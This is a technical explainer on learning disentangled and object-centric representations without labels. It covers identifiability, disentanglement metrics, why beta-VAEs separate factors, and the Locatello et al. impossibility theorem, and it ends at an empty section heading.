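# Can a network learn separate, readable variables and objects without labels?

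## What it means to separate factors and objects

Representation learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a program can turn raw data, such as the pixels of an image, into a shorter list of numbers that is easier to work with. Neural networks usually produce these lists without anyone choosing what each number stands for, and they tend to be hard to read. Work on disentangled representations aims to give each property, such as size or position, its own number, while work on object-centric representations aims to give each object in a scene its own group of numbers. Most of this work is unsupervised, meaning that the network is trained without labels for the properties or objects.

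Each picture in a collection might show one white square on a black background, with only the square's size and horizontal position varying from picture to picture. These two quantities are the factors, and each picture is an observation. A picture of 64 by 64 pixels holds 4,096 numbers, but two are enough to specify it. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual assumption that the factors are drawn at random and the observation is then generated from them.

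An encoder is a network that maps the picture to a few latent variables, numbers inside the model that stand for something not directly observed. A decoder maps latent variables back to a picture. If the two train together to reproduce the pictures, the latent variables have to encode size and position, because the decoder cannot redraw the square without them. But they don't have to be stored separately. One latent variable could hold size and another position, or one could hold size plus position and another size minus position, since a flexible decoder can recover both from the sum and difference and draw the same squares.

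In a disentangled representation, each latent variable encodes a single factor and each factor has its own latent variable. If the factors are size and position, one variable should encode size and another position, rather than their sum and difference. Locatello and colleagues express the same idea by saying that a change in one factor should change one entry of the representation, and they add that no formal definition is generally accepted. This is one reason the field has several disentanglement scores, which can give conflicting results.

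### Why a list of features is not enough

An object-centric representation gives each object in a scene its own group of latent variables. In *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, Dittadi (2022) treats this as a second kind of structure alongside disentanglement. In both cases, the hope is that a program that stores the parts of a scene separately can reuse them in new combinations and is easier for people to interpret.

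A network needs object-centric structure as soon as a scene contains two objects. Suppose it has learned four fully disentangled features: red, blue, square and circle. A picture of a red square and a blue circle switches on all four, and so does a picture of a blue square and a red circle. Because the same features are active for both scenes, later processing cannot recover which colour went with which shape. Cleaner features would not help, since these four are already disentangled. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) illustrates this "superposition catastrophe" with apples and pears, and traces a simple form of it back to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961. It is part of what the paper calls the binding problem, the inability of ordinary networks to combine information spread across the network flexibly and as the situation requires.

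The common remedy is to give the network several slots, as Slot Attention does. A slot is a vector reserved for one object, and all slots share the same format and are interchangeable. One slot then holds "red, square" and another "blue, circle". The assignment of objects to slots is arbitrary, so the scene is represented as an unordered set of descriptions. Slots don't guarantee that the factors within each object are separated. A slot can represent exactly one square and still store the sum and difference of its size and position instead of storing each separately. A network can also separate factors without separating objects.

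It is also unclear what counts as an object. Greff and colleagues hold that the answer depends on context and task, and that even a tree, a hole or a river is hard to define formally. A model could defensibly use one slot per tree or one slot per leaf.

### Recovering variables, exactly or up to a rotation

If both pairs of latent variables reproduce the pictures of the single square equally well, something other than the fit to the data must lead the network to one of them. An inductive bias is anything in the architecture, objective or training that makes a learner more likely to reach some solutions than others that fit equally well. A bias built into the network's structure is an architectural prior. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without inductive biases, so explaining any successful case requires identifying the bias responsible.

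Identifiability is the formal version of success. Factors are identifiable if one can prove, under stated assumptions, that the data suffice to recover them, apart from some class of harmless changes. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, write it compactly. Let $g$ turn the factors $z$ into an observation and let the encoder $f$ turn the observation into latent variables. Running one after the other gives a function $h(z) = f(g(z))$ from true factors to learned ones, and an identifiability result states what $h$ can look like. Three classes are standard:

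- Reordering and rescaling. The first latent variable might be minus three times the position, and the second half the size.
- Reordering plus a separate invertible function for each factor. A latent variable that follows the area of the square in place of its side length falls here.
- Any invertible linear mix, $h(z) = Az + b$. Size plus position and size minus position fall here.

With the two narrower classes, each latent variable still belongs to one factor. With a linear mix it need not. An important special case of the linear mix is a rotation (strictly, an orthogonal transformation, which can include a reflection), and it is worth working through because so many learning objectives cannot detect it. Let size $s$ and position $p$ be independent, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Turn the axes by 45 degrees:

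$$a = \frac{s+p}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b = \frac{s-p}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both $a$ and $b$ again have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is half the variance of $s$ minus half the variance of $p$, which is 0, and for bell curves that makes them independent too. Distances between pictures are the same in the new coordinates as in the old. No information is lost, because $s = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. But increasing $a$ alone makes the square grow and move to the right at the same time.

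A representation can be identifiable up to rotation, meaning that it is recovered as a whole but each learned variable may be a mixture of the true ones. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), networks trained to predict the representation of an observation instead of its pixels, are a current example. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt and colleagues, 2026) studies a version that also pushes the learned variables toward a bell-curve distribution. It proves that if the world's own variables follow bell curves, the best solution recovers them up to a rotation. *DSReg* (2026) contrasts this with the stronger goal of recovering each variable up to relabelling and sign. *SplitJEPA* (2026) explains that the result falls short of that goal because a rotation leaves distances, covariance and predictive structure unchanged in such a world.

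### Scoring the separation

When researchers build the data themselves, they know the true factors and can score a representation against them. The mutual information gap, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, introduced, rests on two quantities from information theory. The entropy $H$ of a factor is the uncertainty about its value, in bits; four equally likely sizes carry 2 bits. Mutual information $I$ is how much that uncertainty falls when one learns the value of something else, as *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) explains it. For each factor $v_k$, one finds the latent variable that shares the most information with it and the runner-up, subtracts, and divides by the factor's entropy. The score is the average over all $K$ factors:

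$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{I_{\text{highest}}(v_k) - I_{\text{second}}(v_k)}{H(v_k)}$$

Suppose the size of the square has 2 bits of entropy. It shares 1.6 bits with one latent variable and 0.2 bits with the next most informative one, so its gap is (1.6 − 0.2)/2 = 0.7. If a rotation spreads the size over two latent variables so that each shares 0.9 bits with it, the gap is (0.9 − 0.9)/2 = 0. Chen and colleagues included the subtraction to penalize such rotations, because averaging the highest value alone would have given rotated representations partial credit.

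The mutual information gap is computed separately for each factor, so it doesn't detect when one latent variable encodes two factors. Suppose the square has four sizes and four positions, and one latent variable numbers the sixteen combinations from 0 to 15 while the others stay constant. That variable shares 2 bits with size and 2 bits with position, and the others share none with either, so the gap is 1, the maximum score.

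DCI disentanglement instead scores each latent variable, using a predictor trained to recover the factors from the latent variables. The score measures how far a variable's importance to the predictor concentrates on a single factor, from 0 (equally important for all factors) to 1 (important for only one). The variable with sixteen values gets 0. DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, and *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact entropy formula.

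The mean correlation coefficient is the average absolute correlation between true factors and latent variables, after each factor is paired with one variable under the best overall matching. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) uses it to check recovery variable by variable. In the 45-degree rotation above, $a$ correlates with size, and $b$ with position, at $1/\sqrt{2}$, so a completely mixed pair of variables still scores about 0.71.

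The scores are less reliable outside ideal conditions. Joshi and colleagues tested them on encoders built by hand, so the right answer was known. When the true factors are strongly correlated, the mean correlation coefficient approaches 1 even for an encoder that mixes them. It was also 1.0 for an encoder that kept one factor and dropped the rest, because it is calculated only from the matched pairs. Random noise scored 0.83 when there were half as many latent variables as samples. Joshi and colleagues put the threshold for concern at about one latent variable per ten samples, and a test of a 4,096-dimensional language model layer on a few hundred examples far exceeds that ratio.

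A result from Eastwood and colleagues bears on whether a network should be designed to separate factors or whether they should be extracted afterwards. When the latent variables are an even linear mix of the factors, DCI disentanglement is 0, the worst possible score, yet a simple linear predictor recovers every factor perfectly from those variables. Fitting that predictor, however, requires labelled examples of the factors.

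### World models without labels

Labelled examples may be scarce in the case that worries some AI safety researchers. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, asks how people could safely use an artificial general intelligence built on learning principles similar to the brain's. On his account, the cortex largely learns from scratch, while the older hypothalamus and brainstem supply innate drives. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses this division and describes the learning part as developing a model of the world, making plans and predicting how well they will work. An artificial system of the same design would therefore contain a world model, a learned model that represents the system's surroundings and predicts how they will change. No programmer would have written the model's entries, and they would have no labels.

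Byrnes allows that people might come to understand any given entry in such a model with enough time, and he favours interpretability research as one part of a plan, but he warns against relying on it. Some entries may defy description, such as the thousands of unspoken rules of thumb behind a charismatic salesperson's manner. Even where careful scrutiny can explain one entry, repeating it for millions would be much harder. The model would also keep changing as the system learned, so the reading would never be finished, and a developer who kept pausing to read would lose to a competitor who did not. Byrnes grants that a brain-like world model may be easier to read than a large language model, but he argues that the same problems would remain.

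Byrnes lists evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, and Joshua Tenenbaum's school of cognitive science, among those likely to reject the premise that the cortex learns from scratch. The two camps may disagree less about readable variables than about the brain. Learning from scratch means that the contents come from experience, but an architecture or an objective can still shape the form those contents take. If each variable held one factor and each slot held one object, each entry could be much easier to read. That would not change the competitive pressure, and a salesperson's rules of thumb might not separate into factors at all.

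### Three different demands

"Readable" covers at least three demands, and a network can meet one and fail the others.

The mutual information gap and related metrics are meant to measure whether a representation has one variable per factor. They require a list of factors, but the same system can be described by different lists. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a circuit with a resistor, where instruments can measure temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Resistance depends on temperature, and voltage is current times resistance, so only two of the four can vary freely. A network that stores just temperature and current has captured the whole state, as has one that stores all four. Which description is appropriate depends on its use, and they argue that nobody can settle that by examining the representation alone.

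Finding the same variables on every training run is a requirement on the method, and separation does not guarantee it. Even a method with the strongest identifiability proof may put size in the first latent variable on one run and minus size in the second on the next, because reordering and sign changes count as harmless. A person who labeled the variables from the first run would then have to match them up again. In practice, runs differ in more than order and sign, since Locatello and colleagues found that random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more to disentanglement than the choice of method. A method can also be reproducible without separating the variables, for example if it returns size plus position and size minus position on every run. In a system that never stops learning, the variables must also stay stable over time, because a label is of little use if the meaning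 of its variable drifts.

Naming variables is a different problem from separating them. The usual way to find a name is to change one latent variable, hold the others fixed, and look at the pictures the decoder produces. If a square in the picture grows, the variable represents size. Separation makes this easier, but outside toy data there may be no word for what changes. A JEPA predicts representations and needs no decoder, so there may be no pictures to look at. A person then has to compare the latent variables with examples whose factors are already known, which means using labels to interpret the variables even though training did not use them.

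## The beta-VAE and why it often separates factors

On simple images, the beta-VAE often learns without labels to put size in one latent variable and position in another, which training an encoder and a decoder to reproduce pictures does not do by itself. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *β-VAE* as a one-parameter change to the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses pictures into noisy latent variables and reconstructs the pictures from them. They attributed the separation to an inductive bias set by the strength of one term in the objective. Later work traced much of the effect to a simplification that VAE designers had adopted to make the computation easier.

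### The two objectives

An ordinary autoencoder maps each picture to a single point. The encoder of a VAE outputs two numbers for each latent variable, a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$, which describe a bell curve of plausible values. A training step on a picture $x$ runs like this:

1. The encoder computes $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ for every latent variable.
2. The program draws noise $\epsilon_j$ from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and sets $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \epsilon_j$.
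3. The decoder turns the noisy values $z$ into a picture.
4. The training algorithm adjusts both networks to raise the objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - \beta \, D_{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. In the second term, the posterior $q(z|x)$ is the distribution that the encoder outputs for the picture $x$. The prior $p(z)$ is the same for all pictures, and under it each latent variable independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the posterior is from the prior. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the ordinary VAE, and the beta-VAE usually sets $\beta$ higher.

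In a standard VAE the noise in one latent variable is independent of the noise in the others. The table of covariances then has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, hence the name "diagonal posterior". The divergence becomes a sum with one part per variable:

$$D_{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \log \sigma_j^2 - 1\right)$$

A latent variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every picture has zero divergence from the prior and carries no information. One with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 has a divergence of about 2.3 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). More precise encoding therefore increases the divergence. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, treat each latent variable as a noisy channel and the average divergence as an upper limit on the information that passes through.

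Raising $\beta$ increases the penalty on every nat, so the encoder makes its variables noisier and the bell curves of similar pictures start to overlap. When a value of $z$ could have come from either of two pictures, the decoder minimizes its squared error by drawing a blend of them, which looks blurred. Equivalently, with squared error, a beta-VAE is an ordinary VAE that assumes $\beta$ times as much noise variance in the pixels (Allen, 2026, *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*). Assuming more noise reduces the penalty for missing fine detail.

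### What the original experiments found

Higgins and colleagues built a set of 737,280 synthetic pictures, now known as dSprites. Each shows a heart, an oval or a square at one of 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions, in one of six sizes and 40 rotations. To score a representation, they generated pairs of pictures that shared one factor and differed at random in the rest. They encoded both pictures, averaged the absolute difference in each variable over many pairs, and trained a linear classifier to identify the shared factor from these averages. If a single variable encodes size, its average difference is near zero when size is the shared factor.

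With $\beta = 4$ the method scored 99.2%, against 61.6% for the ordinary VAE. Principal component analysis (PCA), a classical method that finds the directions in which the pixels vary most, reached 84.9%. Higgins and colleagues inspected the variables and found one for horizontal position, one for vertical position, one for size and two for rotation, which behaved roughly like a sine and a cosine. They describe no variable for shape.

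That suggests the 99.2% score may overstate how well the beta-VAE separates factors, and later results support the suspicion. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) trained beta-VAEs on dSprites in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. The models averaged 0.82 on the same kind of score but only 0.19 on DCI disentanglement, which penalizes a latent variable for following several factors.

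Higgins and colleagues had no full list of factors for CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, so they changed one variable at a time and looked at the decoded faces. A beta-VAE with $\beta = 250$ had separate variables for head direction, emotion and hair style. In the ordinary VAE, the variable that turned the head also changed emotion, gender and the presence of glasses. A beta-VAE trained on pictures of chairs learned a variable for leg style, and its decoder could draw an armchair on a round office-chair base, a combination that was not in the training data.

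Training used no labels, but a person still had to choose $\beta$. The best value differs between datasets and network sizes, and the variables become mixed if $\beta$ is too high or too low. Higgins and colleagues recommend choosing it with a small set of labelled factors or by looking at how each variable changes the picture. *L-VAE* (2025) reports that results depend heavily on $\beta$, and that values below 1 can sometimes separate factors better.

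### Which factors a network encodes first

Burgess and colleagues studied how a network allocates a limited amount of information on dSprites. They gave a simplified model the true factors of each picture and let it rescale each factor and add noise to it. A decoder then drew the picture from the noisy values. A heavy penalty held the total divergence near a target, which rose steadily from 0.5 to 25 nats during training.

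Below 5 nats, the model encoded only horizontal and vertical position, with an equal share of the information for each. At 3.1 nats, its reconstructions were blurs in the right place. It began to encode size at around 6 nats, and size was visible in the reconstructions at 7.3. Shape was recognizable at 15.4 nats, and at 23.8 the model also reproduced orientation. Position comes first because drawing a shape even a few pixels out of place gets many pixels wrong. Once extra precision about position brings little improvement, using the next nat to encode a rough value for size improves the reconstruction more.

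The model received the factors ready-made, so the experiment shows only the order in which they are worth encoding. It can't explain why a network that has to find the factors would give each its own variable. Burgess and colleagues hypothesized that this happens because factors that affect the picture to different degrees need different amounts of precision. A diagonal posterior sets the noise level separately for each latent variable, so the encoder would have to put position and size in different variables to give position less noise than size.

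They also used the gradual increase to train a beta-VAE that had to find the factors itself. On a coloured version of dSprites, the model's variables separately controlled position, size, shape, rotation and colour, and its reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals by eye. They gave no disentanglement score for this model.

### Why the diagonal posterior fixes the axes

The prior makes the latent variables independent, and a larger $\beta$ enforces it more strongly. This does not by itself explain why the method separates factors, because independent bell curves of equal variance remain independent bell curves after any rotation, as the 45-degree example with size and position showed. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, proved that the VAE objective also stays the same when the encoder rotates its output and the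 decoder undoes the rotation, unless the encoder is restricted to a diagonal posterior. An encoder with that restriction cannot rotate its noise along with its means.

Their worked example uses a decoder with two latent variables and three outputs:

$$(x, y) \mapsto (4x + y,\; -3x + y,\; 5x - y)$$

Noise of variance $\sigma_x^2$ in $x$ adds $(4^2 + 3^2 + 5^2)\,\sigma_x^2 = 50\,\sigma_x^2$ to the expected squared error, and noise of variance $\sigma_y^2$ in $y$ adds $3\,\sigma_y^2$. When the means stay fixed and the noise is small, the divergence depends on the noise only through the product $\sigma_x \sigma_y$, so we can fix this product at 1 and find the split that minimizes the added error. That split gives $x$ little noise ($\sigma_x^2 \approx 0.24$) and $y$ a lot ($\sigma_y^2 \approx 4.1$), for a total added error of $2\sqrt{50 \times 3} \approx 24.5$.

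If we rotate the latent variables by 45 degrees and let the decoder compensate, the outputs without noise stay the same. With noise, the two error coefficients become 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest possible error is $2\sqrt{30.5 \times 22.5} \approx 52.4$, more than twice what it was before the rotation. Both variables now affect the output about equally, so much noise in either one causes a large error. An encoder with a full covariance could avoid this increase by correlating the noise in the two variables, which would keep the error the same in every orientation. A diagonal encoder can't correlate the noise, so it can avoid the increase only by rotating the variables back.

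The orientation is best when the two variables change the output in perpendicular directions. In this example, the best orientation is about five degrees from the original axes and lowers the error to about 23.2.

Allen treats the linear case in general. Suppose the data vary along perpendicular directions, the columns of $U$, with variances listed in the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$, and the model assumes pixel noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The best linear decoder is then

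$$W = U(\Lambda - \sigma^2 I)^{1/2} R$$

where $R$ can be any rotation or reflection. All choices of $R$ fit the data equally well. They differ in the posterior covariance that each requires:

$$\Sigma = \sigma^2 R^\top \Lambda^{-1} R$$

If the variances are 10 and 2 and $\sigma^2 = 1$, then without rotation $\Sigma$ has 0.1 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. After a 45-degree rotation, both diagonal entries are 0.3 and the off-diagonal entries have magnitude 0.2, which a diagonal posterior cannot represent. As long as all the variances differ, only reorderings and sign changes of the variables keep $\Sigma$ diagonal. If the posterior has a full covariance, every rotation remains optimal.

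The axes that survive are the principal components of the data, which may not be the factors a person would name. If size and position changed the pixels in overlapping ways, a linear VAE would return two perpendicular mixtures of them. Allen doesn't consider this a loss, because in the linear bell-curve model the data contain no information about the original axes. It is still a limitation for someone who wants a variable that represents size.

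### From lines to curved decoders

Real decoders are nonlinear, so the argument has to work locally. Rolínek and colleagues assume that each latent variable in use carries little noise and that the decoder is close to linear over the range of that noise. Minimizing the error due to noise, at a fixed total divergence, then makes the columns of the decoder's Jacobian perpendicular at every data point. Each column lists how the pixels respond to a small change in one latent variable. Two columns are perpendicular if their pixel-by-pixel products add up to zero.

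Allen replaces the approximation with an identity that holds at the optimum of any VAE with bell-curve posteriors and pixel noise:

$$\Sigma_x^{-1} = I + \frac{1}{\beta\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[J^\top J - (x - d(z))^\top H\right]$$

Here $d(z)$ is the decoded picture, $J$ the decoder's Jacobian and $H$ its table of second derivatives. If the left side is diagonal, the right side must be too, and the off-diagonal entries of $J^\top J$ measure how far the columns of $J$ are from perpendicular. The pressure towards perpendicular columns is indirect, because it applies to an average over the values of $z$ that the encoder produces for a picture, and because off-diagonal entries in the two terms could cancel. Allen suggests that these gaps may explain why VAEs separate factors on some runs and not on others. By the same identity, a larger $\beta$ widens the posteriors and so extends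 the region in which the pressure acts.

### Removing the diagonal posterior

If this account is right, a VAE with a less restricted posterior should separate factors less well. Rolínek and colleagues trained a beta-VAE with a full-covariance posterior on dSprites. It scored 0.12 on a measure adapted from the mutual information gap, compared with 0.33 for the standard beta-VAE and 0.09 for an autoencoder without noise. Allen varied $\beta$, with five runs per setting, and found that separation broadly increased with $\beta$ under a diagonal posterior but showed no clear trend under a full-covariance one.

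Simon and colleagues went further. They first point to normalizing flows, invertible networks that learn the probability of each picture exactly. Training a flow with an independent prior penalizes dependence between latent variables just as training a VAE does, yet standard flows do not separate factors. They then replaced the diagonal posterior of a beta-VAE with one that a flow generates, and kept the rest of the architecture and training the same. A flexible posterior can match the prior more closely, so if independence were the whole explanation, separation should have improved. It fell on both dSprites and 3DShapes, a set of rendered pictures of coloured solids in a room. These are averages over ten random seeds, with the spread between seeds:

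| Images | Posterior | DCI disentanglement | Mutual information gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | diagonal | 0.188 ± 0.097 | 0.107 ± 0.071 |
| dSprites | flexible | 0.098 ± 0.031 | 0.044 ± 0.019 |
| 3DShapes | diagonal | 0.535 ± 0.303 | 0.228 ± 0.179 |
| 3DShapes | flexible | 0.184 ± 0.039 | 0.062 ± 0.022 |

If the spreads are standard deviations, the drop in average DCI is around three standard errors on each dataset, which is fairly strong evidence for an effect. But the averages are much less informative about any single run. On dSprites, a diagonal model one standard deviation below its average scores about 0.09, no better than the typical flexible model. Someone who trains one beta-VAE without labels cannot directly tell whether the run is good.

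A flow also makes the posterior more complicated to train, so the swap may change more than the axes. The full-covariance experiment changes less and points the same way, which weakens that objection. The prior could still matter. A variant called β-TCVAE keeps the diagonal posterior and adds a direct penalty on dependence between variables, and it averaged 0.296 on dSprites in the same comparison. Simon and colleagues conclude that separation needs both ingredients, and they prove that perpendicular effects can identify factors under further assumptions.

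### Where the method fails

The best-known drawback is blurred reconstructions. *Denoising Multi-Beta VAE* (2025) attributes the blur to the information that a large $\beta$ removes from the latent variables. On simple images, the blur can be avoided. Allen lowered $\beta$ from 1 to 0.001 during training on dSprites and obtained sharp pictures and good separation. Burgess and colleagues had earlier obtained similar results by raising capacity.

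A more serious problem for anyone reading the variables is that some factors never get a variable. Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, works out a minimal case with two equally common prototype pictures and a single latent variable. The variable distinguishes the pictures only if the square of half the distance between them exceeds $\beta\sigma^2$. Below that threshold, the posterior collapses to the prior and the decoder draws the average of the two. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 4 therefore doubles the distance the pictures need to remain distinguishable. Whether a factor gets a variable depends on how much it changes the pixels, which may have little to do with its importance. A small object on a road, for example, could matter a great deal to a driver but fall below the threshold.

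Too few latent variables also cause problems. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of VAE on five datasets in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*. They found that the beta-VAE did worse on complex data when the number of factors approached the number of latent variables, but they ran each combination only three times.

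This explanation doesn't cover factors that affect the image equally. If the two variances in Allen's linear example were both 2, $\Sigma$ would be diagonal for every rotation, and the diagonal posterior would no longer select any axes. Horizontal and vertical position in dSprites seem to be such a pair, since Burgess and colleagues found that they receive equal shares of information. Yet Higgins and colleagues observed that the position variables usually line up with the horizontal and vertical axes. This is probably because positions in dSprites fill a square evenly instead of following a bell curve. Simon and colleagues note that for evenly spread positions, independence favours the horizontal and vertical coordinates, so the prior may select the axes here, even though the diagonal posterior cannot.

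Correlated factors are harder to separate because the prior favours independent variables. Hair length and gender, for example, are different properties, but they are statistically related in photographs of people, so the objective can push the network to recombine them. Higgins and colleagues aimed from the start to separate only independent factors, and allowed the rest to stay mixed in other variables. Kalinin adds that even when groups of similar data line up with the latent axes, the axes need not correspond to separate physical factors.

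Natural images combine several of these difficulties, and they usually come without a list of true factors to check the learned variables against. The variables that Higgins and colleagues present as discoveries in the celebrity photographs include one that changes an elderly man into a younger woman. A person can describe what this variable does, but it combines age and gender.

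## The 2019 impossibility theorem and the study of 12,000 models

The beta-VAE separates factors when its built-in biases happen to suit the data, and mixes them when they don't. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that no method, whatever its objective, can disentangle every data set by learning only from the observations, without further assumptions. In the same paper, they trained more than 12,000 models to measure how well six existing methods do on simple pictures whose factors are known.

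### Theorem 1

Suppose there are at least two factors $z_1, \dots, z_d$, and that they are independent, with a probability density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Theorem 1 then guarantees infinitely many invertible functions $f$ that map the set of possible factor values onto itself and have two properties. For all $i$ and $j$, and for almost every $u$,

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0,$$

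and for every $u$,

$$P(f(z) \leq u) = P(z \leq u).$$

The first condition means that a small change in any one factor changes every new variable $f_i(z)$. Locatello and colleagues call such variables completely entangled with the factors. The second condition means that the new variables have exactly the same joint distribution as the factors, so they are also independent and cover the same ranges. The 45-degree rotation of size and position has both properties when the factors follow bell curves. The theorem guarantees that a function with both properties exists for independent factors with any density.

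The result has a forerunner in independent component analysis, the study of how to recover independent signals from observed mixtures of them. Comon showed in 1994 that the signals can be recovered if the mixing is linear and they don't follow bell curves. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that this generally fails when the mixing can be any nonlinear function. Locatello and colleagues cite both results and describe their main addition as an explicit construction of variables that are completely entangled with the originals.

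### A worked example on the unit square

Evenly spread factors make a good test because an ordinary rotation of them is detectable. If size and position are independent and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, their pairs evenly fill a unit square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, whose coordinates are not independent, because a point near a corner has an extreme value of one coordinate and must have a middling value of the other. This kind of dependence probably determines the axes for horizontal and vertical position in dSprites.

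The proof removes the clue by a detour through bell curves:

1. Replace each factor value by its percentile, written as a number between 0 and 1. Size and position on the unit square already are percentiles, so nothing changes here.
2. Replace each percentile by the value at that percentile of a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The percentile 0.50 becomes 0, and 0.84 becomes about 0.99.
3. Take the sum and the difference of the two values, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$. This is the 45-degree turn from before (strictly, a turn combined with a reflection, which the proof allows).
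4. Convert the results back into percentiles, and from there into factor values.

In symbols, $f(u) = g^{-1}(h^{-1}(A\,h(g(u))))$, where $g$ is step 1, $h$ is step 2 and $A$ is the orthogonal matrix of step 3. On the unit square, with $\Phi$ for the function that gives the percentile of a bell-curve value, this becomes

$$f(u_1, u_2) = \left(\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(u_1) + \Phi^{-1}(u_2)}{\sqrt{2}}\right),\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(u_1) - \Phi^{-1}(u_2)}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\right).$$

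Here are four points worked through:

| Size, position | Bell-curve values | After the turn | New variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 0.50, 0.84 | 0, 0.99 | 0.70, −0.70 | 0.76, 0.24 |
| 0.84, 0.50 | 0.99, 0 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.76, 0.76 |
| 0.84, 0.84 | 0.99, 0.99 | 1.41, 0 | 0.92, 0.50 |

When the size is 0.50, moving the position from 0.50 to 0.84 changes the new variables from (0.50, 0.50) to about (0.76, 0.24). When the size is 0.84, the same move changes them from (0.76, 0.76) to (0.92, 0.50). Each new variable depends on both size and position, and the mixture is nonlinear because the same move raises the first variable by about 0.26 at one size and 0.16 at the other.

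Individual points move, but the overall distribution stays uniform. Step 2 produces two independent variables with bell-curve distributions, step 3 keeps them independent and bell-shaped, and their percentiles therefore fill the square evenly. Any orthogonal matrix without zeros would work in step 3, so there is an infinite family of these transformations.

### Two collections that no test can tell apart

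Two programmers could each generate pictures of a white square. The first picks a size and a position at random and renders the square. The second picks two numbers $u_1$ and $u_2$ at random, computes the size and position as $f(u_1, u_2)$, and renders the square with the same code. The first programmer's factors are size and position, while the second's are $u_1$ and $u_2$, and changing $u_2$ alone changes both the square's size and its position.

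Size and position have the same distribution in both collections, so the pictures do too. An encoder that outputs size and position is perfectly disentangled for the first collection and completely entangled for the second. The reverse is true of an encoder that outputs $u_1$ and $u_2$. A method that sees only the pictures can't tell which collection they came from, so it must fail on at least one. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this problem remains even with infinite data, whereas even simple supervised classifiers would then converge on the right answer.

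Almost anyone asked to describe the pictures would choose size and position over the second programmer's factors, which look unnatural. That preference comes from what people know about objects and want to do with them, not from the pictures. To get human-readable variables from a self-organized model, someone has to build in that kind of preference through the design or the choice of data, or supply it afterwards with labels.

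### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 is about arbitrary data, so it does not rule out success on a particular kind of data with a particular kind of model, as Locatello and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that success requires a model with an inductive bias towards one solution and data with a structure that makes this solution the right one. The diagonal posterior of a beta-VAE provides such a bias. If size and position change the pixels in perpendicular directions and to different degrees, the bias favours size and position in both programmers' collections, which is right for the first programmer's collection but wrong for the second's.

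The construction also depends on a decoder flexible enough to absorb $f$. A learner restricted to linear decoders could not represent the second programmer's rendering code, which is why linear independent component analysis avoids the problem. In much of the later theory, researchers look for restrictions weaker than linearity that still exclude $f$. A 2026 claim to have overturned the impossibility, for example, relies on an added assumption about how the factors act on the image.

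The proof covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for correlated ones. It also concerns only the form of a representation, because $f$ is invertible and so loses no information about size or position.

### The experiment

The theorem leaves open whether the biases of real methods match the structure of real data, so this has to be tested by experiment. Locatello and colleagues tested six variants of the VAE. They included the beta-VAE and AnnealedVAE, the version from Burgess and colleagues that gradually lets more information through. They also included FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, which penalize dependence between the latent variables, and two versions of DIP-VAE, which push the variables towards zero correlation and equal variance.

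Each of the six methods has one main setting, its regularization strength, such as $\beta$ in the beta-VAE. The team tried six strengths per method and trained each combination with 50 random seeds, which determine the network's starting weights and other chance events in training. The seven data sets were dSprites, three noisier versions of it, and pictures of cars, toys and coloured solids. That makes 6 × 6 × 50 × 7 = 12,600 models, about two and a half years of work for a single graphics processor. All the models shared one network architecture with ten latent variables, and the team fixed the design before seeing results. They computed six disentanglement scores for every model, including the mutual information gap and DCI disentanglement.

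An early finding was that a stronger penalty generally made the noisy samples $z_j$ less dependent on one another, as intended. But people use the means $\mu_j$ as the representation, and for most methods these became more dependent as the penalty grew. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalizes correlation between the means directly. Added noise can make the samples much less correlated than the means. For example, if two means are identical for every picture and have variance 0.1, and each sample adds independent noise of variance 0.9, the means have correlation 1 and the samples only 0.1.

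### How much the method matters

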